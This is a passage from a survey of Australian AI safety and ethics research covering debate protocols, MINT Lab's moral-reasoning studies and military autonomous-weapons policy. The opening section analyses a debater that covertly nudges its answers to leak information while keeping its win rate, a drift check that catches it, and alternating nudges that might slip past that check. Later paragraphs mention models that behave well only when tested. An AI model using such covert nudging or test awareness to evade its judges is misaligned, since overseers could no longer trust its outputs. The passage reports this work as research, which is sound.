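The nudge barely changes A's chance of winning if $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, where $d$ is at least 150 and is larger for computations in which small errors have large effects. If an honest A would win 90 per cent of the time, a nudging A wins between 88.7 and 91.3 per cent of the time. The information the nudge reveals about the hypothesis grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, until there is nothing left to reveal. With $d$ at 150, the limit on $\Delta$ is 1/2,400, and at that limit $\Delta^2T$ reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps.

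As a remedy, Holland and his co-authors also let B complain about drift by asking the judge to average A's signed errors over a window of recent steps. Honest errors tend to cancel out, but a steady nudge does not. With a window of 1,024 steps, the judge can catch a nudge of 1/4,800, half the earlier limit. A debater who nudges that much wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest one with a true claim still wins at least three in five. The judge has to do more work because it audits the whole window. A debater could presumably escape detection by nudging up and down in a prearranged order so that the errors cancel. Holland and colleagues claim only that the check limits the strategy they studied.

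This work is theoretical, with no experiments on a language model, and some of the numbers are far from practical. Even with $d$ at 150, the judge needs at least 19 million samples to settle one challenge, and each sample would be a human opinion if that step requires one. The theory also measures how much information the judge has, not whether it persuades her, so she may have clues about the maintenance and draw no conclusion from them. The work is still useful to anyone designing such a scheme, because it shows that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else the winning side has conveyed.

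Irving and his colleagues in London also have doubts about how far debate can go. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. They argue that debate and similar methods may not work for this, because none has a good way of combining evidence whose errors are related. For example, if ten tests clear a model but all assume that it cannot tell when it is being tested, all ten results are unreliable if that assumption is wrong. Guardrails that share a language model have the same weakness.

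They add that people train these agents partly on human approval, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that human reviewers miss. Most sciences eventually correct such errors through experience, but researchers cannot safely learn that way whether a very powerful system is misaligned, because they might find out only after its release. The CSIRO project has to solve this problem to give the government confidence in systems more capable than its own testers. Its British partner, the AI Security Institute, is also funding others to work on the problem through its Alignment Project, which is now worth £27 million and has awarded its first 60 grants.

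### Adelaide, and the jobs at CSIRO

In December 2024, Data61 and the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML), at the University of Adelaide, set up the Responsible AI Research Centre. The South Australian government is also a partner. According to AIML, the centre is partly intended to attract leading researchers to the state. Its work has four themes: misinformation, the safety of AI in real applications, systems that can identify the limits of their knowledge, and systems that can reason about cause and effect.

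With the last two, the centre looks more closely at how models work than Lu's catalogues do. A system that estimates its uncertainty well should be right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives its answers 70 per cent confidence. If the welfare chatbot could do this, the department could send the doubtful claims to experienced staff. Cause and effect matter because the chatbot's data might show that claimants who submit many documents are often refused. It would be wrong to conclude that the documents count against them, since officials may ask for more evidence in weak cases.

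Lu's group had about 40 full-time research scientists and engineers in August 2025, in five teams, one of which works on diversity and inclusion. The group is large compared with the other cases, though only part of its work concerns safety. Its senior staff also hold other posts. Zhu was acting director of Data61 in late 2025, and according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), he represented Australia on that report's expert advisory panel.

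In November 2025, CSIRO announced that it would cut 300 to 350 research jobs, after earlier rounds had removed several hundred across the agency. The new cuts were planned for its environment, health, agriculture and minerals units, so Data61 was not a main target. But the headcount of 40 predates the announcement, and it is not clear how many of those posts remain.

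## Moral and political philosophy of AI at the Australian National University

At the Australian National University, the philosopher Seth Lazar and his colleagues have asked who has the right to set ethical principles for AI, and what a machine must be able to do before anyone can trust it to apply them. Data61's engineers, by contrast, work out how to build software that meets principles the government has already adopted. Lazar and his colleagues began with political philosophy and now also run experiments on language models, which brings part of their work close to alignment.

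### Humanising Machine Intelligence

Higher Education Whisperer's *Humanising Machine Intelligence* (2018), a report from the event, describes four teams pitching for a single ANU Grand Challenges award in September 2018. The winner was Humanising Machine Intelligence (HMI), a plan to bring together the university's computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists. ANU promised it more than A$1.5 million a year for at least three years. Lazar, then head of the School of Philosophy, led the project.

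The university announced that HMI would design AI to promote "Australian values". Lazar added that there was no single set of Australian values. Australians disagree about morality and settle their disagreements by voting, arguing in public and reviewing what governments do. He thought the values in a machine should be democratically legitimate too.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Colin Klein took part, as did the political scientist Toni Erskine and the machine learning researcher Robert Williamson. Two of HMI's research fellows, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Alban Grastien, taught an advanced AI course in the computer science school. ANU also lists three policy papers by Will Bateman of its law school, the first co-written with Julia Powles of the University of Western Australia. The papers covered legal audits of AI in the public sector and a model law for registering systems that make decisions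 by algorithm.

Shannon Vallor, an American philosopher of technology, gave the launch lecture in August 2019. According to ANU, she argued that technology should strengthen people's ability to act as moral agents instead of doing their moral reasoning for them. Lazar later spent much of his time testing how well machines reason about moral questions.

HMI has no clear end date. Its members met in December 2023 to celebrate their achievements and discuss the future, and in August 2026 a computing group at ANU still called itself a core partner in the project. In April 2022, Lazar founded the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, which continued HMI's philosophical work with outside money. MINT Lab values his ARC fellowship at $1 million. It also reports US$1 million from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for research on language model agents and US$480,000 from the Survival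 and Flourishing fund for work on AI safety.

### Who may decide, and how

In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), which first appeared in 2022, Lazar analyses automated systems that companies and governments use to exercise power over people. These systems determine what people may know and have, and what options are open to them. Power here means the ability to shape other people's lives. It needs a justification but is not always wrong, since parents and judges have it too.

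*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) uses a bail hearing to set out Lazar's three questions about any use of power. The first is who may exercise it, and why, for example, a magistrate may decide the conditions of someone's bail when a passer-by may not. The second is how the magistrate must exercise it, which includes giving notice, treating like cases alike and allowing a challenge. The third is what the power may be used for.

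The welfare chatbot could do well on one of these and badly on the others. If it decides every claim correctly, it serves a proper purpose, but a claimant who cannot contest its advice still has a complaint about how the department uses its power. If the law gives the decision to an official, and she approves whatever the chatbot recommends, the company that trained the model may in effect be deciding who gets paid, though nobody authorised it to do so. Better accuracy doesn't resolve either complaint, which is why Lazar thinks making AI fair and beneficial is not enough.

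He applied the argument to private companies in *Lecture I: Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), first given at Stanford. The American philosopher John Dewey wrote that steam and electricity had changed how people live together more than any earlier influence. Lazar argues that computing has done the same, because algorithms now stand between buyers and sellers, speakers and audiences, and friends, so whoever runs such an algorithm governs the relationship. A platform can make an action impossible where a state could only punish it, and can change its rules overnight.

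Defending a platform on the grounds that users consent and may leave is reasonable for a small shopping site. The defence is weaker when a person's customers or relatives are all on one service, since leaving then means losing them.

Lazar also defends a duty to explain automated decisions, but he grounds it in democracy. Members of a political community must be able to tell whether those with power over them use it legitimately, so the powerful must be able to explain their tools to the public. In "No Right to an Explanation" (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, an affiliate of the lab, argued against the common view that each individual has a right to an explanation. The two positions are compatible, because the department might owe the public an account of how the chatbot works even if it did not owe any particular claimant an explanation of why she was refused.

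### Automated influence and whom an agent serves

In "What's Wrong with Automated Influence" (2021), Claire Benn and Lazar examined systems that collect people's data and use it to target messages that change their behaviour. They argued that the usual objections, which concern privacy, exploitation and manipulation, are each weak when applied to a company's treatment of one person but stronger when applied to the whole system.

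A user who agrees to share her data has little to complain about, but the company can combine it with data from millions of others to predict the habits of someone who refused, which threatens that person's privacy. Manipulation can also be a problem at scale. An advertisement that changes one mind in ten thousand hardly controls anybody, but if 50 million people see it, it changes 5,000 minds, which could decide a close election. Asking each user for consent does little about either problem. Benn and Lazar conclude that the underlying problem is a crisis of legitimacy, and therefore a political one.

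AI agents could make the dominant platforms more powerful, because an agent that books, buys and reads on someone's behalf sees nearly everything they do. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn that these platforms will deepen surveillance and make it harder for users to leave if they control the agents. They propose "agent advocates", controlled by users, that could block tracking, help people switch services, coordinate with other users, or decide whether an article is worth its price. To make this possible, they call for public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own, open technical standards, and competition rules.

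The proposal shifts power but does not settle how an agent should treat other people. The assistant in Zhu's story was serving its user loyally when it cancelled a stranger's gym reservation. An advocate needs limits on what it will do for its owner, and it will face situations that no rule covers. The lab's other main line of research is on whether a language model could work out those limits for itself.

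### Why a verdict is not enough

Most tests of a model's morality give it a short story, ask whether somebody acted wrongly and compare its answer with people's answers. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 such studies published between 2020 and 2025. All but one scored verdicts, and three-quarters compared them with a reference answer. Fewer than half asked the model for its reasons, and only three tested whether it could recognise when it needed more information.

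A model can reach the right verdict through bad reasoning. In the lab's analogy, a system that perfectly predicted how people answer maths questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as believing that division always makes a number smaller. Test stories also make the task easier, because their writers leave out irrelevant details such as the weather and the furniture, and use words like "steal" and "betray", so the model never has to identify what matters. Snoswell and colleagues liken this to doing 99 per cent of the work for it.

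The reference answer is a problem too. On hard cases reasonable people disagree, and a majority can contradict itself. Suppose three people judge whether a man wrongly broke a promise:

| | Did he promise? | Was the promise binding? | Was breaking it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, but there is a majority for the view that he broke a binding promise and also a majority for the view that he did nothing wrong. A model that agreed with the majority on every question would therefore be incoherent.

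Snoswell and his co-authors would instead look for what people expect of one another in a society with many moral views. A reasonable agent gives verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Its stated reasons must also be the ones that produced the verdict. None of the 69 studies had checked this, even though work such as Turpin's had shown that a model's explanations can be misleading.

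### Testing what models notice

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) split moral reasoning into five tasks and tested six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on each. In the first experiment, the models and members of the public answered 12 cases from published collections. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and picked the better one on each task, without being told that some came from machines.

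The second experiment used 12 new cases, with loaded words removed and the relevant facts hidden among irrelevant ones. It added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people judged the pairs.

| Task | Models better than the public, published cases | Models worse than the public, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the morally relevant features | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Weigh their importance | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
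| Give reasons why they matter | 1 of 6 | None |
| Reach a clear overall judgement | 1 of 6 | None |
| Spot missing information | 4 of 6 | None |

No model did significantly worse than the public on any task in the first experiment. In the second, the models mostly did about as well as the public once they had the relevant facts, but several had trouble identifying those facts.

The differences were modest. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a score β and estimates the chance that judges prefer A's answer to B's:

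$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}$$

The public's score is set at 0. GPT-4o scored 0.33 at identifying relevant features on the published cases, so judges would prefer it to the public 58 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 on the new cases, so they would prefer it to the public 41 per cent of the time. The judges agreed only loosely, since on average about 73 per cent of them sided with the majority on any comparison, compared with about 62 per cent if ten judges chose at random.

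The human answers were not typical either, because the researchers had chosen the best answer to each case. The philosophers did no better than the public. Either the public reasons as well as philosophers do about everyday dilemmas, or untrained judges don't recognise expert reasoning. The second possibility would make every score in the study less reliable. The new cases differed from the old in wording and familiarity as well as noise, so the models may have done worse partly because they could no longer rely on cases from their training data.

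Kilov and colleagues concluded that existing tests may substantially overestimate models' moral abilities. The lab's view has since become more favourable. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues generated 1,000 cases and added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. They then compared the features that eight newer models listed with and without these additions. The length of the lists often changed, but their meaning stayed about the same.

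Kilov and Yanik Guyot's method does not need human judges, who are costly and increasingly use AI to fill in surveys, or a second model as judge, which would need the ability being tested. But a model could give a stable list that was wrong. They rely on earlier studies for the claim that models do well on clean cases, and they measure meaning with software that turns text into numbers. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, another paper from the lab, Zhu and Lazar (2026) warn that such software is not sensitive to moral differences, so it can score two statements as similar even when they differ on a point that matters.

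Menghang Zhu, of Renmin University in Beijing, and Lazar re-examined a pessimistic result from *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis of each dilemma should mention. Leading models' free answers covered about 70 per cent of a checklist. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same models to write their own checklists, these covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' items broke the benchmark's own rule on generality, and that rewriting those items raised the models' scores by 18 points on average.

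Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, covered 86 per cent, about as much as the best model, though its free answers had scored only 54 per cent. Either small models have nearly as much knowledge of ethics as large ones, or writing a long list is an easy way to cover most points, particularly when a language model marks the matches. Zhu and Lazar accept that writing a checklist shows knowledge and that organising it into a sound judgement takes more.

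Some researchers doubt that moral competence applies to machines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if moral competence requires responsibility and concern for others, current models have none. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) accepts a more modest idea of competence and proposes to measure it by structural conditions instead of by comparison with human answers. For safety, the more pressing question is whether a model acts on what it knows. MINT Lab calls the failure to do so the gap between knowing and doing, and in its 2026 programme it plans to test whether agents notice moral problems that nobody has pointed out to them.

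### Agreements that people would endorse

A competent model would still need some way to decide between people with different interests. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025), which Lazar and two of his ANU colleagues co-wrote, starts from contractualism, the view that the right principles are those that people with different values would agree to in fair conditions. It argues that because nobody can negotiate every decision, an AI should approximate the agreement with methods that take less time and effort, such as following a rule, asking what would happen if everyone did the same, or simulating a negotiation.

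They score an arrangement by multiplying together what each person gains from it, compared with having no arrangement. Suppose an agent needs a protected file on a shared drive and cannot reach the colleague who owns it. Opening that one file and leaving a note would be worth 4 to the agent's user and 3 to the owner, who also needs the project finished. Copying the whole folder would be worth 7 to the user and 1 to the owner. Copying gives the larger total, 8 against 7, but opening one file gives the larger product, 12 against 7. The product favours arrangements that are good for everyone, and it falls to zero if somebody gains nothing.

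The agent then picks the method of deciding, $m$, that does best after subtracting its cost $C$:

$$\max_{m}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m)\right]$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement the method leads to and $\Delta u_i$ is person $i$'s gain. If the agent follows the rule "never open other people's files", it gains nothing and uses no resources. If simulating a negotiation uses resources worth 5, the agent comes out ahead by 12 − 5 = 7. If each person gained only 1, negotiating would leave the agent 4 behind, and it should keep to the rule.

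Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 cases like this one. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules used little text but did badly on those cases. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly always right but used the most text. Models told to choose a method according to how unusual and serious the case was did well with a moderate amount of text. The researchers wrote the cases and marked as correct whatever the ideal bargain would recommend, so the experiment tested whether models can follow the method, not whether the method gives the right answers.

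The choice of method also depends on the agent recognising an unusual case, the skill that *Discerning What Matters* had found weakest. A simulated agreement is also not binding. In the 1970s, Ronald Dworkin objected to John Rawls's theory of justice on the grounds that a hypothetical contract is not a contract, and his objection has more force when an agent imagines the owner's consent while trying to get the file. Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali have argued elsewhere that language models should support public debate but not automate formal democratic decisions. Levine and colleagues allow for this by reserving real negotiation for new situations that affect many people, though the agent still has to decide which situations those are.

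Daniel Kilov and Nick Schuster argued in 2025 that people need a good reason to accept an AI system's answers on controversial questions. They held that training a model on human ratings or a written constitution neither gives people good evidence that its answers are right nor settles the questions by a fair political process. Bargaining works well when people want different things, because each can give something up, but much less well when they disagree about whose interests count. Two people who disagree about whether animals have rights cannot settle the matter by comparing their own gains, and the animals take no part in the bargaining.

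### Sociotechnical AI safety

Lazar's political work also shaped his criticism of AI safety research. In July 2023 he and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published an editorial in *Science* titled "AI safety on whose terms?" They argued that a narrow technical agenda could not deal with the dangers of advanced AI, because those dangers arise in the social systems that build and use it. Perfect control over a model, for example, would not help the public if those in control used it to dominate others. The lab then held workshops on sociotechnical AI safety at Stanford in November 2023 and in Rio de Janeiro in June 2024. The Stanford meeting brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability.

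Others have made similar complaints. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) argues that AI safety researchers are interested in society mainly when human survival is at stake. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and argues that safety is a property of whole systems and can never be designed into a model alone, a view close to that of Salmon's group in Queensland. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws lessons from past disasters and recommends senior safety positions, rewards for people who point out problems, and honest reviews after near misses. It criticises model audits and documentation as strongly as alignment, and calls them unvalidated rituals when nobody can explain how they improve safety.

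Lazar and Nelson are right that controlling a model is not sufficient for safety, but that is no reason to do less work on control. An official with the power to stop a system still needs to know when to stop it, and she could not learn this from tests if the AI behaved well only when tested. Better institutions cannot supply that knowledge, which has to come from technical research such as Murfet's on what networks learn or the CSIRO group's on debate. Many technical researchers accept that they need help from other fields. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that AI safety needs social scientists because methods that rely on human judges depend on how people reason.

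Lazar himself has treated catastrophic risk as worth attention. He lectured on it at Purdue University and at a European workshop on fairness in early 2024, and held a workshop on it at ANU that March. The lab's affiliates disagree about how large the risk is. One of them, David Thorstad, has argued that the case for runaway growth in machine intelligence rests on poorly supported assumptions.

The lab's most direct argument about catastrophe is *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), by doctoral student Tim Dubber and Lazar. They argue that armed forces have reasons to build AI agents that carry out cyber attacks on their own, and that such weapons could do damage far beyond their targets. Rivalry between states makes restraint difficult, and software crosses borders easily. Dubber and Lazar propose political agreements, AI systems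 for defence, and backups that let essential services run without computers.

The harm in this argument comes from states competing to use AI agents, so it does not require an AI that rebels against its makers. The agents may at first do what their commanders intended. The Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face have since made it easier to believe that agents can break into real systems without a person directing each step. But neither caused damage close to the collapse of a power grid, and whether damage would spread that far depends on how quickly defenders could isolate and repair failed systems.

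### Baltimore and Canberra

MINT Lab reports that it moved from ANU to the School of Government and Policy at Johns Hopkins University in January 2025. Its 2026 programme carries only the Johns Hopkins name. The programme allocates 70 per cent of the work to moral and other normative competence, 20 per cent to the governance of agents and 10 per cent to political philosophy for a world with far more capable AI. Current projects include tests of moral reasoning about insurance claims and military targeting, and a study of whether training a model to comply with rules damages its moral reasoning.

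Part of the lab remained in Canberra. Its manager, Daniel Kilov, and his colleagues Secil Yanik Guyot and Caroline Hendy listed only ANU as their affiliation in the July 2026 paper on moral sensitivity. The lab had also held a retreat at the university's coastal campus in May 2025. Lazar listed both ANU and Johns Hopkins on the July paper but only Johns Hopkins on the one he wrote with Zhu a month earlier. In September 2026, the biography on the Carnegie Endowment's *Seth Lazar* page still listed him as a professor at ANU and did not mention Johns Hopkins.

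## Ethics of military autonomous systems

In 2007 Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argued that if a weapon chooses its own targets and does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, nobody can fairly be blamed. He concluded that armed forces should not use such weapons. The Department of Defence later paid Australian universities to work on making autonomous systems trustworthy, while Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons.

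### The responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an uncrewed aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing malfunctions. The machine has reasons for the attack, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. His argument runs as follows:

1. An army fights justly only if somebody can answer for the deaths it causes. It owes its enemies at least that much respect, and without it no court could punish war crimes.
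2. The programmers cannot answer for this bombing unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer about the weapon's limits, and a system that learns from experience will make choices they could not predict.
3. A commander answers for a shell that lands in the wrong place, because she accepted that risk when she gave the order. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, her orders do not determine what it attacks.
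4. The machine cannot answer either. Punishment has to make the guilty suffer, and no foreseeable machine could suffer in a way that we would take seriously.
5. Nobody can answer for such deaths, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Sparrow compared the weapon to a child soldier, who makes real decisions but is not fully responsible for them, and whose commander does not fully control him.

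Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than the paper's title suggests. He accepted that the cruise missiles and torpedoes of his day raised no new problem, and that having a human approve every shot would avoid the dilemma. But he doubted that this arrangement would last, because battles were getting faster and an enemy could jam the radio link. The war in Ukraine has borne out his concern about jamming, since both sides have used drones that can finish an attack after it cuts them off from their pilots.

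*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal, argues that there is no middle ground between tool and agent. Either the machine makes genuine decisions and is responsible for them, or it carries out decisions made by its designers and users, who are responsible. Sparrow's child soldier is a good answer to the first claim, but the second is harder for him to answer because most present systems look much more like tools than like children.

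Other philosophers have proposed a "blank cheque", in which a person of high enough standing agrees beforehand to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. An officer who volunteers could not easily call the punishment unfair. But the victims' families would see someone punished who had no part in choosing their relatives as targets, which falls short of the respect that Sparrow wanted. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* addresses the claim that there would be no one to punish.

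Lawyers can also point out that a commander is reckless, and therefore at fault, if she knows that a weapon mistakes tractors for rocket launchers and sends it over farmland. That leaves the cases in which everyone took proper care. Sparrow accepted that war produces accidental deaths for which nobody is to blame, and objected only to weapons that typically cause such deaths. The size of the responsibility gap therefore depends partly on how often these weapons would surprise people who had taken proper care, which is a question for testers as well as philosophers.

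Sparrow later moved to a different objection. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he argued that the case for letting machines choose targets, at least in some restricted settings, was stronger than critics had admitted. He still opposed it, arguing that killing by machine fails to show respect for the enemy as a person. A reply with the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), disputes the contrast with ordinary weapons. The objection does seem to count against ordinary weapons too, since an anti-tank mine shows its victims no more respect than a robot would.

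### A defence centre with an ethics programme

The Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre opened in Brisbane in 2018 to develop uncrewed and autonomous systems that the armed forces could rely on. GovTech Review's *Trusted autonomous systems developed for Defence* reports federal funding of A$8 million a year, up to A$50 million over seven years. According to Australian Defence Magazine, the centre's first members were BAE Systems Australia, the weapons company DefendTex, RMIT University and Defence's science organisation.

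Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, and Jai Galliott of UNSW Canberra led the ethics and law programme. UNSW Canberra teaches the cadets of the Australian Defence Force Academy. Defence's contribution to the programme was A$5 million, according to press reports in 2019.

Liivoja's research group, Law and the Future of War, studied how existing law applies to autonomous systems. Much of its work concerned Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges a state to check that a new weapon is lawful. A lawyer reviewing a rifle can mostly leave the choice of target to the soldier. If software recognises the targets, the reviewer has to check whether it can distinguish fighters from civilians, and check again after an update. Damian Copeland, a former military lawyer in the group, studied how to carry out such reviews. *Australia's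 approach to AI governance in security and Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) presents them as a central part of Australia's controls.

At UNSW Canberra, Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed roughly 900 trainee officers in 2019 about serving with autonomous systems. The trainees were more comfortable with machines under close human control than with machines that could decide to use lethal force. The sample is large for military ethics, but the trainees were near the start of their careers and few had been in combat. Their answers are better evidence of how much persuading the armed forces would need to do than of whether the weapons are justified.

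Galliott also worked with Jason Scholz, the centre's chief executive, on what they called minimally just AI, or MinAI. It would only prevent attacks on forbidden targets, for example by diverting a missile when it recognises a red cross, and would not select targets itself. In a later project with the centre, the company Athena AI developed software that helps operators recognise people and places protected by law.

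### Three days in Canberra

In July and August 2019 the air force, Defence's scientists and the centre held a workshop for 104 people from 45 organisations, including arms companies, universities and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Lazar spoke at it. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for project teams based on the workshop's results.

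Participants wrote short claims on an online platform, attached evidence and voted. Kate Devitt, the lead author, had co-designed the platform and ran the company that licensed it, an interest she declared in the report. About 56 people used the platform, producing 84 claims, 227 pieces of evidence and 964 votes. A claim became the basis of a topic only if more than 80 per cent of voters agreed with it and its evidence scored highly under the organisers' formula, which subtracted the evidence against it. After consulting Defence, the organisers arranged the results into 20 topics under five headings, which they called facets.

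In a hypothetical case, a drone circles above a rural road, looks for rocket launchers and sends proposed targets to an operator. She accepts or rejects each one, and a missile launched from elsewhere strikes those she accepts. The parts of this process raise different problems for her unit.

| Facet | Question | Some of its topics | What the unit would have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who is responsible for AI? | Education, command | Who approved the software, the area and each strike, and whether the operator knows how the drone fails |
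| Governance | How is AI controlled? | Effectiveness, human factors, confidence | What she sees, how long she has, and how she can stop the mission |
| Trust | How can AI be trusted? | Testing, supply chain, misuse | Where the training images came from, and whether an enemy could jam or deceive the drone |
| Law | How can AI be used lawfully? | Protected symbols and surrender, de-escalation | Whether it recognises an ambulance or raised hands, and what happens if a launcher carries a false red cross |
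| Traceability | How are the actions of AI recorded? | Explainability, accountability | Whether an investigator could reconstruct what she saw and why she agreed |

An operator's approval may be a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the system's reported confidence can be misleading. An ordinary image classifier divides its confidence among the categories it was trained on. If those don't include tractors carrying irrigation pipes, it may label one a rocket launcher with 91 per cent confidence because no other category fits better. Devitt and her co-authors therefore wanted a system to report how likely it is that the object belongs to any of those categories.

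Suppose 2,000 vehicles pass in a week, ten of them launchers. The drone spots nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, so it sends the operator 29 proposals, of which 20 are mistakes. She may catch most of the mistakes if she has an hour for each proposal, but she will probably approve too many if she has ten seconds and has spent months watching the drone get easy cases right. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. Devitt and her colleagues cite the idea as a risk for Defence.

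### The checklist, the matrix and the plan

Devitt and colleagues provided three tools. One is a checklist that a team uses to describe the military context, the decisions the AI supports, how it works with its operators and resists misuse, the ethical frameworks the team relies on, the experts it has consulted, and its testing. For the drone, an honest description of how the system works with its operator would have to include the ten seconds.

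The risk matrix is a table with a row for each activity. One row for the drone might contain these entries:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Test the drone over farmland |
| Ethical issue | Mistaken targets |
| Risk | High |
| Action | Count false proposals and retrain with images of farm vehicles |
| Timeline | Two quarters |
| Outcome | No more than one false proposal per 1,000 harmless vehicles |
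| Person responsible | Head of testing |
| Status | Half complete |

At that rate the operator would receive about two false proposals a week instead of 20. The matrix has a serious flaw, though, and the questions in the facets are much better. Under the matrix's instructions, the team estimates the risk "to the project objectives" of ignoring the issue. In the published example, removing bias is beneficial because it reduces risk to the project, for instance by increasing support from stakeholders. A team that followed the instructions literally would rate a farmer's death by the trouble it caused the programme.

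For larger projects whose ethical risk passes a threshold, the contractor would also write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan. The plan would describe how the software works with people, what prevents misuse, which legal and ethical experts advised on it, when they would test it, and how the contractor would supervise subcontractors. It would also answer the question attached to each facet, and Defence could use it in an Article 36 review. The report does not specify the threshold, which matters because contractors have an interest in staying below it.

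The method may only partly satisfy Sparrow. It names a person for each risk before anyone is hurt, so investigators would have someone to question afterwards, but it does not give that person more control over the system. For a drone that only proposes targets, the documentation is probably mostly sufficient, provided the operator has time to refuse. For one that keeps learning after release, the named officer could have to answer for behaviour that nobody had tested.

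There is little evidence that the method improves a weapon. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) used Athena AI as a case study of the method. Four of the six authors worked at the centre, one worked at Athena AI, and the sixth was Liivoja. They can explain how the project approached ethics, but outsiders would have to judge whether the product was safer as a result. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Case Study* applied the method, with help from ANU, to a tactical command system that was still only an idea.

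### What Defence adopted

There is no public sign that Defence made the method compulsory. The report was presented as the views of a workshop, and the assurance plan as an unapproved draft. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released the report as support for the "potential development" of policy.

The Australian Department of Defence published its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* in March 2026. The policy imposes three requirements on all AI in the department and the armed forces, from research to retirement. Use must be lawful, follow a set of principles (accountable, explainable, human-centric, reliable and secure, and designed to limit bias and unintended harm), and have controls in proportion to its risks. The policy cites the national AI ethics principles of 2019 and the government's general AI policy of 2024 as sources. It does not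 list the method among its related documents, and it contains no checklist or matrix. The policy and the method overlap a good deal in substance, but this may be because both draw on the same national principles.

It addresses the responsibility gap with an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for the system at its present stage and must document its risks, limits and controls before handing it on. Humans remain accountable whatever the machine does. This is close to accepting responsibility for the system's actions in advance, except that the officer must first understand the risks. The officer would typically manage or sponsor the capability, and so may be far removed from the operator who has ten seconds to decide.

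The policy lists several arrangements, from direct human oversight to machines working with other machines, and leaves the choice to the Accountable Officer. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Under its rule on Article 36, staff are to seek legal advice early and consider reviews at more than one stage, which fits the Queensland lawyers' recommendations.

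Critics mostly accept the principles of Defence's AI policy but doubt its detail. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, calls it the right policy but asks what standard a soldier must meet when an ally's AI recommends a target and the soldier has seconds to decide. The policy does not solve this problem for drone operators. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force*, by contrast, warns that the duties of traceability and accountability may not suit modern electronic warfare systems, which jam and deceive enemy sensors.

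### Walsh and the case for a ban

Walsh helped organise a 2015 open letter, published through the Future of Life Institute, in which thousands of AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They warned that such weapons would need no rare materials, would soon be cheap, and would reach terrorists and dictators. In 2017 he released a second letter at a conference in Melbourne, signed by 116 founders of AI and robotics companies. In 2018 he led a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with an arms company. The boycott ended within days, after KAIST's president promised not to develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

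Walsh mainly fears that autonomous weapons would let a small group kill on a scale that once took an army, because it would no longer need thousands of soldiers willing to obey. Unlike the problem that concerns Sparrow, this danger would remain even if someone could answer for every death. Walsh's concern is closer to catastrophic risk than most of the defence centre's research is. Dubber and Lazar worry about military cyber agents, which raise a similar problem although they are not physical weapons.

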